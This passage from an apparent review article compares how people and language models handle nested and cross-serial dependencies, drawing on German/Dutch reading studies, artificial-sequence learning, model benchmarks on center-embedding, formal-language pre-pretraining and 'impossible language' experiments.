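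Because the original sentences and individual responses no longer exist, *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (Yadav, Frank and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study online with new written sentences, using the German verb forms that most speakers prefer. Participants rated each sentence on a slider from 0 to 100, then chose which of four statements was true. In the first experiment, they read at their own pace. In the second, which had 266 participants after exclusions, the words appeared one at a time at a fixed pace. The table again gives the extra difficulty compared with the paraphrases, calculated from the paper's statistical estimates.

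| Reading | Verbs | Dutch | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 | 2.8 | 15.3 |
| Free | 3 | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| Fixed pace | 2 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Fixed pace | 3 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The German order was harder in every row. Adding a third verb widened the difference between the languages only when the sentences were presented at a fixed pace, and an alternative statistical analysis didn't support this effect. The two groups understood the sentences about equally well, so the 1986 result holds for how difficult the sentences feel but not clearly for how often people misunderstand them. Neither study found any sign that crossing is harder than nesting.

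Practice doesn't explain the difference. In web text searched by Yadav and colleagues, the two-verb sequences from their test sentences occurred about 78 times per million sentences in German and 52 in Dutch, so German speakers had more experience with the order they found harder. The three-verb sequences occurred three times in about 250 million Dutch sentences and never in about 600 million German ones. Yet even at a fixed pace, people chose the right statement about a three-verb sentence roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with the one-quarter expected from guessing. People can therefore apply both patterns to combinations of verbs they have probably never encountered.

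### Why the higher pattern can be easier

The hierarchy concerns strings of every length, so it may not reflect how much work a listener does to understand one short sentence. Yadav and colleagues mention a parser for minimalist grammars whose running time could grow with the 28th power of sentence length in the worst case, but on average grew roughly with the cube.

Bach and colleagues explained their result by the order in which information arrives. In the Dutch sentence, the first verb in the row completes "Hans has seen", and each later verb adds to something the listener has already understood. In the German sentence, the first verb in the row gives "the children swim", which the listener has to hold in memory until the last verb connects it to Hans. In 1990, Joshi described a parsing machine for tree-adjoining grammars that similarly has to keep items on its stack longer for the German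 order than for the Dutch.

Yadav and colleagues favour dependency locality theory, in which two words are harder to connect the further apart they are. In a typical three-verb sentence, counting each noun phrase as one word, the longest German dependency spans six words and the longest Dutch one spans four. But the distances in their diagrams add up to 16 for German and 18 for Dutch. The theory therefore explains the result only if difficulty depends mainly on the longest dependency rather than the total.

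If crossing clauses are no harder to understand, it is unclear why crossing dependencies are so rare in real text. Yadav and colleagues suggest that they may be harder to produce, which comprehension experiments can't rule out.

### Invented sequences

To test people without the help of meaning or years of practice, psychologists teach them invented sequences. In 2004, Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser reported that people could distinguish AⁿBⁿ sequences from (AB)ⁿ sequences, but that cotton-top tamarin monkeys could not.

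The main objection is that a listener can pass this test by counting the A's and B's or, when the sequences are short, by remembering a few patterns. Counting is enough for some nesting in English too. *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* gives the example "anti-anti-missile missile missile", where only the number of words matters because every "anti" is the same. But in most nested sentences each noun has its own verb, so later experiments paired each A with a particular B.

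Julia Uddén and colleagues showed Dutch speakers such sequences of letters over nine days. The participants learned both the nested and the crossed patterns but did better on the crossed ones, possibly because Dutch had given them practice. De Vries, Petersson and colleagues tested this explanation in *Processing multiple non-adjacent dependencies* (2012) by comparing Dutch and German speakers, and found that native language made little difference. Both groups had trouble with the middle pair in nested sequences but not in crossed ones. Readers of English make a similar mistake when they overlook the missing verb in "the mouse the cat the dog chased died".

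*Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?* (Öttl, Jäger and Kaup, 2015) used spoken syllables paired by their first consonant, such as "del" and "dol". Participants heard 240 sequences of four, six or eight syllables, either all nested or all crossed, and then judged new ones. In the first experiment, the wrong sequences all followed the other pattern, and two participants said they had just checked where the first syllable's partner came.

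The second experiment added wrong sequences in which the first or the last pair was in the right place but the others were not, so checking a single pair would no longer have been enough. The 40 participants still did better than chance on both patterns, and about equally well on each. But every test sequence now had six syllables, so checking two of the three pairs was equivalent to checking all three. Participants could therefore have succeeded with a rule for sequences of exactly six syllables, which a finite-state automaton can apply.

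Results also depend on the cues available. When Susana Silva and colleagues removed repetitions and visual symmetry from written sequences, participants could no longer reject incorrect ones, whether they had learned nested or crossed patterns. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012) report more success with invented grammars that had phrases and word classes. Their participants learned relations between distant word classes without being aware of it, and learned more than which words tend to occur together.

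### Producing sequences instead of judging them

Producing a whole sequence is a stricter test than judging one, because people can often judge correctly with only part of the rule. In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues asked participants to touch symbols on a screen in a nested order. American adults, adults from an Indigenous group in Bolivia and children aged three to five generalized to new combinations, while monkeys needed extra training. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* later extended the method to birds. But with four symbols, participants can succeed by learning only that the first and last belong together and that opening symbols come before closing ones. Success at this length doesn't show that they have learned a rule that works at any depth of nesting.

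Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, tested longer sequences. They trained 100 adults to touch blue shapes and then the matching red shapes, either in the same order (crossing) or in reverse (nesting). Training began with two sets of four shapes. Participants then received new sets of four, six and eight shapes, with no corrections on their first five attempts at each length. The adults learned both patterns and extended them to longer sequences, but they found crossing easier to learn and to produce.

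The time between touches suggested how participants stored the blue shapes. With a stack, the last blue shape is available first, so nesting should be easy. With a queue, crossing only requires reading the list from the beginning, but nesting requires stepping through the whole list to find the last shape, then through a slightly shorter list to find the one before it, and so on. When nesting with a queue, people should therefore take longest to touch the first red shape and less time for each later one. The timing data and a statistical model both favoured a queue, even for people who had learned the nested pattern. This fits the familiar finding that people can repeat a longer list of digits forwards than backwards.

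The experiment shows that people can follow a nested rule without remembering items the way a pushdown automaton does, but not that they understand sentences with a queue. The participants were deliberately ordering shapes, while a listener understands a nested clause partly by working out how it describes a noun. Participants also practiced with six shapes, and were corrected, before they saw eight. In other studies that Ferrigno and colleagues cite, some adults who had learned sequences with one or two levels of embedding could judge sequences with three, but others could not.

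These experiments are better evidence that people can learn general nested and crossed rules than that every learner does. Their sequences were also far shorter than those in most experiments on neural networks.

### Agreement in nested clauses

Researchers have tested pretrained language models on nested English sentences, often by checking subject-verb agreement. In "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how opinion on such sentences changed within two years.

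In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, both transformers from 2019. The models were almost perfect on short sentences such as "the keys that the man holds are for his car". When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" was added between the inner noun and its verb, they got the form of the verb wrong more often than right. People generally do better on these sentences.

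Andrew Lampinen replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair, because only the people had received instructions. He put two example sentences in the prompts of two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The version with 7 billion parameters then did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion did better than people on almost every nested structure. Both improved further with eight examples.

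The examples may have taught the models something about the task, but Lampinen points out that two examples contain less information than the instructions people received. A bigger limitation is that he changed the model as well as the prompt. His results show that the earlier failure was not due to a limit on transformers in general, but they don't establish that Lakretz's models would have succeeded with examples (the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters).

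Research on crossing dependencies in natural language is harder to interpret. In 2022, Konstantinos Kogkalidis and Gijs Wijnholds tested Dutch versions of BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. They generated Dutch sentences from a mildly context-sensitive grammar and trained a small additional network to find each verb's subject from BERT's vectors. The network did poorly, and they concluded that the models had not acquired these dependencies. But the network may have failed to extract information that the vectors contained, and these models are much smaller than current ones. Dutch nouns also don't show case, so the test relied on the grammar's pairing of nouns with verbs, not on a difference between correct and incorrect strings. Shieber's Swiss German clauses would allow a more direct test, since a model that has learned the dependencies should assign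 a higher probability to a clause with the right case than to the same clause with the wrong one.

### Answering questions about nested sentences

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 language models the same questions about difficult English sentences. One sentence was "the man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with the question "Who did the student like?" They also used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. For example, readers of "while the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" tend to think the man hunted the deer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with o3 and GPT-5 set to reason only briefly.

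| | Two nested clauses | Garden-path sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, instruction-tuned | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| o3 | 98.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 46.8 |

The people saw one word every half second, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer. The models' input contained the whole sentence, along with examples of the task that used other structures. The difference between 32% and 98% therefore partly reflects the reading conditions. Someone with the sentence on paper and plenty of time would probably score much higher than 32%.

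In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested whether models rely on meaning, using sentences with up to six nested clauses. Half the sentences describe likely events, such as a cat chasing a mouse, and half describe unlikely ones, such as "the waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that guesses from what cats or waiters usually do should fail on the unlikely sentences.

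The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on the simplest questions, which ask who did what.

| Nested clauses | Likely events | Unlikely events | Likely, with reasoning | Unlikely, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, the model handled one or two clauses well whether or not the events were likely, but with deeper nesting it did much better when they were likely. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely on meaning instead of structure as nesting gets deeper. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two sets of sentences also differ in other ways. A language model wrote the likely ones, while an algorithm produced the unlikely ones by swapping verbs. Many of the swapped verbs come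 with a preposition, as in "the horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", which makes it harder to see where one clause ends and the next begins.

The benchmark's hardest questions are less informative because some have debatable answers. One asks for "the consequence of the dog's involvement" in a sentence where a startled dog barks, and the expected answer is "none". Without reasoning, Claude got fewer than half of the hardest questions right, even when the sentence had only one nested clause and described a likely event.

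The human sample is too small to support firm conclusions. On sentences about likely events, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as the number of nested clauses rose from one to four. Each score comes from three people who each answered six questions about one sentence, so the higher score at four clauses than at three may be chance.

Nesting also affects models that aren't answering questions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared nested sentences such as "the potters that the politicians advised were waiting" with sentences such as "the politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The words of the nested sentences were less predictable to all six models tested. In the earlier layers, the nested sentences also had a higher intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent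 ways the models' vectors vary from sentence to sentence. In later layers the difference disappeared or reversed.

People also find the nested version harder, but this doesn't prove that the models have trouble for the same reason. The nested sentence type is rarer, and "potters" is the object of its relative clause rather than the subject, which itself makes a sentence harder.

### Whether better than human means less human

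A language model that answers questions about four nested clauses more accurately than people do is a worse model of how people process language, because a theory of human processing has to explain people's difficulties as well as their successes. A model that is nearly always right does not predict that each additional clause makes a sentence harder, that readers overlook a missing middle verb, or that people find German nesting harder than Dutch crossing.

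Some researchers think these limits are part of linguistic knowledge itself. The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue in *The language faculty that wasn't* that people learn nested and crossed constructions one by one, using a general ability to learn sequences. In their view, limits on that ability, together with experience of a particular language, determine how much nesting people can handle. If they are right, a model that can handle six nested clauses has learned something people never learn.

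Those who separate competence from performance can defend the model, because a model with the same rule as speakers but a better memory should outperform them. Lappin cites a similar explanation by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, who attribute the models' advantage to nearly perfect access to earlier words. The results of Amouyal and colleagues fit this explanation. Across all 31 models, accuracy differed from people's by 33 percentage points on average for nested clauses, which strain memory, but by only 17 for garden-path sentences, which require readers to abandon a wrong interpretation.

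Ziv and colleagues don't accept this defence for current language models. They see no sign of an underlying competence hidden by limited resources, because they see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how a model handles center-embedding. The results with reasoning count against their view. A model that reasons before answering can use the text it writes as scratch paper, much as a person does to multiply numbers too large to multiply in their head. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on six nested clauses about unlikely events from 43% to 92%.

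Language models are trained on text that explains center-embedding, so Claude may have improved by following an explicit recipe, such as pairing the last noun with the first verb. A student can use the same recipe to analyse a sentence in a language they barely speak, so the improvement doesn't prove that the rule was part of the model's ordinary knowledge of English.

Choosing a less capable model would make the scores look more human, but it wouldn't explain the human limits. Amouyal and colleagues found that the weakest models did badly on both the difficult sentences and their simpler equivalents, while the strongest did well on both. Only models in between showed the human pattern of doing clearly worse on the difficult version. A researcher could pick a model whose accuracy matches people's, but the match would result from the choice. A model chosen for other reasons would be more convincing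 if, like people, it lost track of the middle verb first and had less trouble with Dutch crossing than with German nesting.

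## Whether formal-language results carry over to natural language

Transformers that fail on formal languages made of brackets or repeated strings can still answer questions about nested English clauses. Natural text may not require the general rules that formal benchmarks test, because its nesting is shallow and its words give clues to who did what. Alternatively, transformers may learn in a way that happens to suit human language. To investigate, some researchers train a network on a formal language and measure whether it then learns natural text faster. Others compare how well a network learns a real language and an altered version that supposedly no human could learn.

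### Training on brackets before English

In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky reported that training LSTMs on music, computer code or brackets helped them predict natural language. In 2023, they compared formal languages from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy and found that context-sensitive ones helped most.

Hu and colleagues doubted that the hierarchy alone could explain this, because transformers can't learn every context-sensitive language. They proposed that a language helps only if its dependencies are hierarchical, like those of human language, and a transformer can learn its rule in a form that works on longer strings. They treated a language as learnable in this sense if it has a program in C-RASP, the small programming language for counting.

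They compared a Dyck language with one type of bracket, a Dyck language with 64 types, the copy language ww, and Shuffle Dyck, also with 64 types. In Shuffle Dyck, each type of bracket must balance on its own, but different types need not nest, so ([)] is as correct as ([]). *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which one balanced string for each type is interleaved with the others in any way. Shuffle Dyck is not context-free, but a transformer can recognize it with one count per type, without storing the order of the open brackets.

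Hu and colleagues briefly trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on one of these languages, a phase they call pre-pretraining, and then trained it on about 665 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. The table shows the results for the best length of pre-pretraining. Loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, so lower is better. The grammar test checks whether the network gives "only Bill would ever complain" a higher probability than "even Bill would ever complain". The last column is the loss on passages that repeat a list of words.

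| Training before English | C-RASP program? | Loss on English | Grammar test (%) | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Dyck, 1 type | Yes | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| Dyck, 64 types | No | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Shuffle Dyck, 64 types | Yes | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| ww | No | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Other English text | | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Random numbers | | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |

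Training a network on either Shuffle Dyck or the 64-type Dyck language before English saved about 3,570 steps of English training. The initial training took only 500 steps with Shuffle Dyck, compared with about 1,000 with the Dyck language. In a larger test, a billion-parameter network trained this way reached the usual loss after 1.10 billion tokens instead of 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer.

Local statistics don't explain the whole benefit of training on Shuffle Dyck, because training on strings with the same short sequences but without its bracket rule helped less. Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the network's attention heads that mattered most for Shuffle Dyck. After the English training, the network predicted English better with only those heads than with the same number chosen at random.

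The support for the C-RASP condition is weaker. The 64-type Dyck language helped more than the one-type language, even though only the one-type language has a C-RASP program. The copy language has neither a C-RASP program nor hierarchical structure, so its failure can't show which of the two matters.

Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tested the condition with an invented language that puts markers beside its brackets to show which ones belong together. This language reduced the training needed by 31% on average, against 29% for Shuffle Dyck, a difference well within the variation between runs. They argue that C-RASP can't define the language because the markers must stand directly next to certain brackets, but the version of C-RASP that can look at the previous symbol might be able to define it. Their procedure builds each clause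 from three fixed layers and puts clauses side by side without nesting them. If the published description is complete, the language is regular, which would mean that a language can help without requiring a context-free or context-sensitive grammar.

### Shuffle Dyck and Swiss German

Hu and colleagues describe the crossing brackets in Shuffle Dyck as a model of the crossing dependencies in Swiss German, but the two are only partly alike. Let round brackets stand for accusative nouns and their verbs, and square brackets for dative nouns and theirs. In the crossing construction, if an accusative noun comes before a dative noun, their verbs must come in the same order, as in ([)]. Shuffle Dyck allows this crossing but doesn't require it, since it also accepts ([]), where the verbs come in the opposite order.

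Shuffle Dyck contains the language from Shieber's proof. If we keep only the strings where all the round opening brackets come first, followed by the square opening, round closing and square closing brackets in that order, we get aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. But counting is enough for that language, and ww′ is a closer match to the full construction. Shuffle Dyck is more like German scrambling, where only the numbers have to match.

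If crossing brackets prepared a network for crossing dependencies, training on Shuffle Dyck should help most with languages whose dependencies often cross. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested this prediction on English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. They found no stable correlation between how often a language's dependencies cross and how much the training helped. With six languages and large differences between runs, they could have missed a modest effect.

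Hu and colleagues also limited their training strings to 16 open brackets at once, so a finite-state automaton could recognize their version of Shuffle Dyck, although it would need about 27 quadrillion states. The network may have learned the much simpler rule with no depth limit, but the benefit to English doesn't depend on whether it did.

### What the network gains

Riazhskykh and colleagues reproduced the benefit for English but found it less reliable for the other languages. They trained their smallest networks with 48 combinations of natural language, formal language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Bracket training helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for 22. Seven of the 20 consistent gains were in English.

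*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compute used for training on formal languages would be better spent on natural text. Formal-language training never produced a significantly lower loss than the same amount of compute spent on natural text, even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. Adding a phase of training on the formal language Shuffle Dyck to a fixed amount of text did help when there were 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared by a billion.

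A network's starting weights also affect the results. Stern and colleagues repeated an experiment that used cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, in place of brackets. They first found that automaton training improved perplexity by 5.4%. Changing the scale of the initial word vectors then improved the network without automaton training by 9.0%, which eliminated the difference between the two. Part of what looked like useful knowledge from formal training may therefore have been compensation for poorly chosen starting weights.

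Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in larger experiments, but explained it differently. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, they trained networks with up to 7 billion parameters, some on up to 100 billion tokens. Bracket training raised average scores on tests of reading, science and common sense, and it saved at least 21 billion tokens for a network with 3 billion parameters. But they kept the initialization method fixed, so these results don't answer Stern and colleagues' objection.

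In Yamaguchi and colleagues' main experiments, Shuffle Dyck improved memory for repeated word lists in all 12 combinations of network size and text, but stably improved grammar in only one. Cellular automata, which involve no nesting, raised the general scores by 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for Shuffle Dyck. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the networks learn to retrieve a particular earlier item rather than to prefer grammatical structure.

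Better retrieval can't be sufficient, though, because in Hu and colleagues' experiment, training on ww improved the network's score on repeated lists but made it slightly worse at predicting English.

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a natural language or on Shuffle Dyck, replaced everything tied to the old vocabulary, and then trained them on English. After 10 million words of English, the best network first trained on German had 35% lower perplexity than one with no earlier training, and the best network first trained on Shuffle Dyck had 11% lower perplexity.

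Networks first trained on natural text had an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. After the sequence "a b c", it predicts c the next time b appears. Fittschen and colleagues built this circuit by hand in an untrained network with no knowledge of language, and the network got the full benefit of earlier training on English.

Training on Shuffle Dyck did not produce this circuit. Its benefit was smaller but lasted longer, and by 300 million words it exceeded the benefit of earlier training on English. The source of the Shuffle Dyck benefit is still unclear. Transfer to natural text is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about syntax, because a general copying mechanism can also produce transfer.

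### Languages that no human is supposed to learn

Chomsky has argued that language models are poor theories of human language because they learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of the same text, made by shuffling the words of each sentence, reversing all or part of it, or moving a verb's agreement marker four words to the right. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, as measured by its perplexity during training, and the researchers took this as evidence against Chomsky's claim.

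Not all of the shuffled versions were fair comparisons. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the hardest one used random shuffles, which can add up to about 2.2 bits of uncertainty per word to a ten-word sentence. Even a perfect learner would therefore predict it less well. Reversing every sentence adds no uncertainty, because a sentence has the same probability in either direction.

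Hunter stated his objection in the title of a 2025 article, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. In the marker experiment, the altered rule places the marker by counting four words from the verb, while the rule it is compared with places the marker directly after the verb, which is also a fixed distance (zero). GPT-2 may therefore have preferred the shorter distance without preferring rules about phrases. A better experiment would compare the counting rule with one that places the marker after the verb's whole object, at the same average distance from the verb.

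Later studies used more languages. Ziv and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. The table shows how they altered the text, with R and V standing for the added markers. They compared each alteration that added a marker with a version that had the same marker but ordinary word order.

| Alteration | "the dog chased the cat yesterday" becomes | Harder than the unaltered version? |
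|---|---|---|
| Reversal from a random point | the dog R yesterday cat the chased | Yes, in the three languages reported |
| Full reversal | yesterday cat the chased dog the | Not in Italian |
| First and third words swapped | chased dog the the cat yesterday | No, easier in all four languages |
| Marker three words after the verb | the dog chased the cat yesterday V | Yes, in the three languages tested |

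Fully reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew also had lower perplexity than unaltered English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) and *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) likewise found no general boundary between real and impossible languages. In the second study, each altered language scored close to the real language it came from.

Comparing perplexities across languages is risky. In Ziv and colleagues' texts, a single symbol replaces every word outside the 50,000 most common. Languages with many word forms, such as Russian, probably contain more of these symbols, which could lower their perplexity whether or not they are easier to learn. The word-swapping result is stronger evidence against a human-like bias, because the altered text has lower perplexity than the original text in the same language.

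Kallini and colleagues' result has some support. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on natural text, 1.63 on text with a parity rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text, though each figure comes from a single run. Any preference small models have for natural language may weaken as models grow. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) finds that larger models learn the impossible languages too and become less sensitive to structure.

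Two of Kallini's co-authors replied to critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They think the useful question is which biases explain a model's successes and failures, not whether it can learn impossible languages at all. Their main example is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. A learner biased toward information locality would find most human languages relatively easy to learn, even without any grammar-specific knowledge.

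They also point out that in a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Critics of language models reply that people may learn such rules as puzzles. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures. But if so, a learning curve alone can't show whether a person or a network is treating something as a language.

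Mita and colleagues trained networks on a formal language first and then on ordinary or reversed English. Networks trained first on Shuffle Dyck learned both about equally well. Those trained first on a language based on minimalist grammar, in which phrases move only to the left, learned ordinary English more easily. When a network learns natural word order more easily, at least part of the reason can therefore be its earlier training rather than its architecture.

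### Altered languages and the Chomsky classes

Most of these alterations don't change a language's place in the hierarchy. Reversing every sentence of a context-free language gives another context-free language, because reversing the right side of every grammar rule produces the reversed sentences. Swapping the first and third words, or delaying a marker by three words, takes only a fixed amount of memory, so it can't move a language out of the context-free class or the multiple context-free class. If such a version is harder for a network than English, that can't be because it belongs to a higher class.

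Reversing the words of each sentence from a random point onward can change a language's class in the Chomsky hierarchy. If the marker for that point falls between the nouns and the verbs of "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", the verbs become "died bit chased", in the same order as their nouns. The dependencies, which were nested as in German, now cross as in Dutch. Ziv and colleagues found this version harder to learn, but clauses of this kind are so rare in real text that they can hardly explain the difference.

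El-Naggar and colleagues note that an altered corpus keeps the richness of real text but also many other properties of the original language, so it is hard to isolate one cause. A direct test of the classes would need two versions of the same text that differ only in whether the noun-verb dependencies in clauses with several verbs nest or cross. Both versions would need case marking, so that pairing a noun with the wrong verb is an error. Pre-pretraining could provide a similar test by comparing nested brackets with ww′, but none of these studies used ww′.
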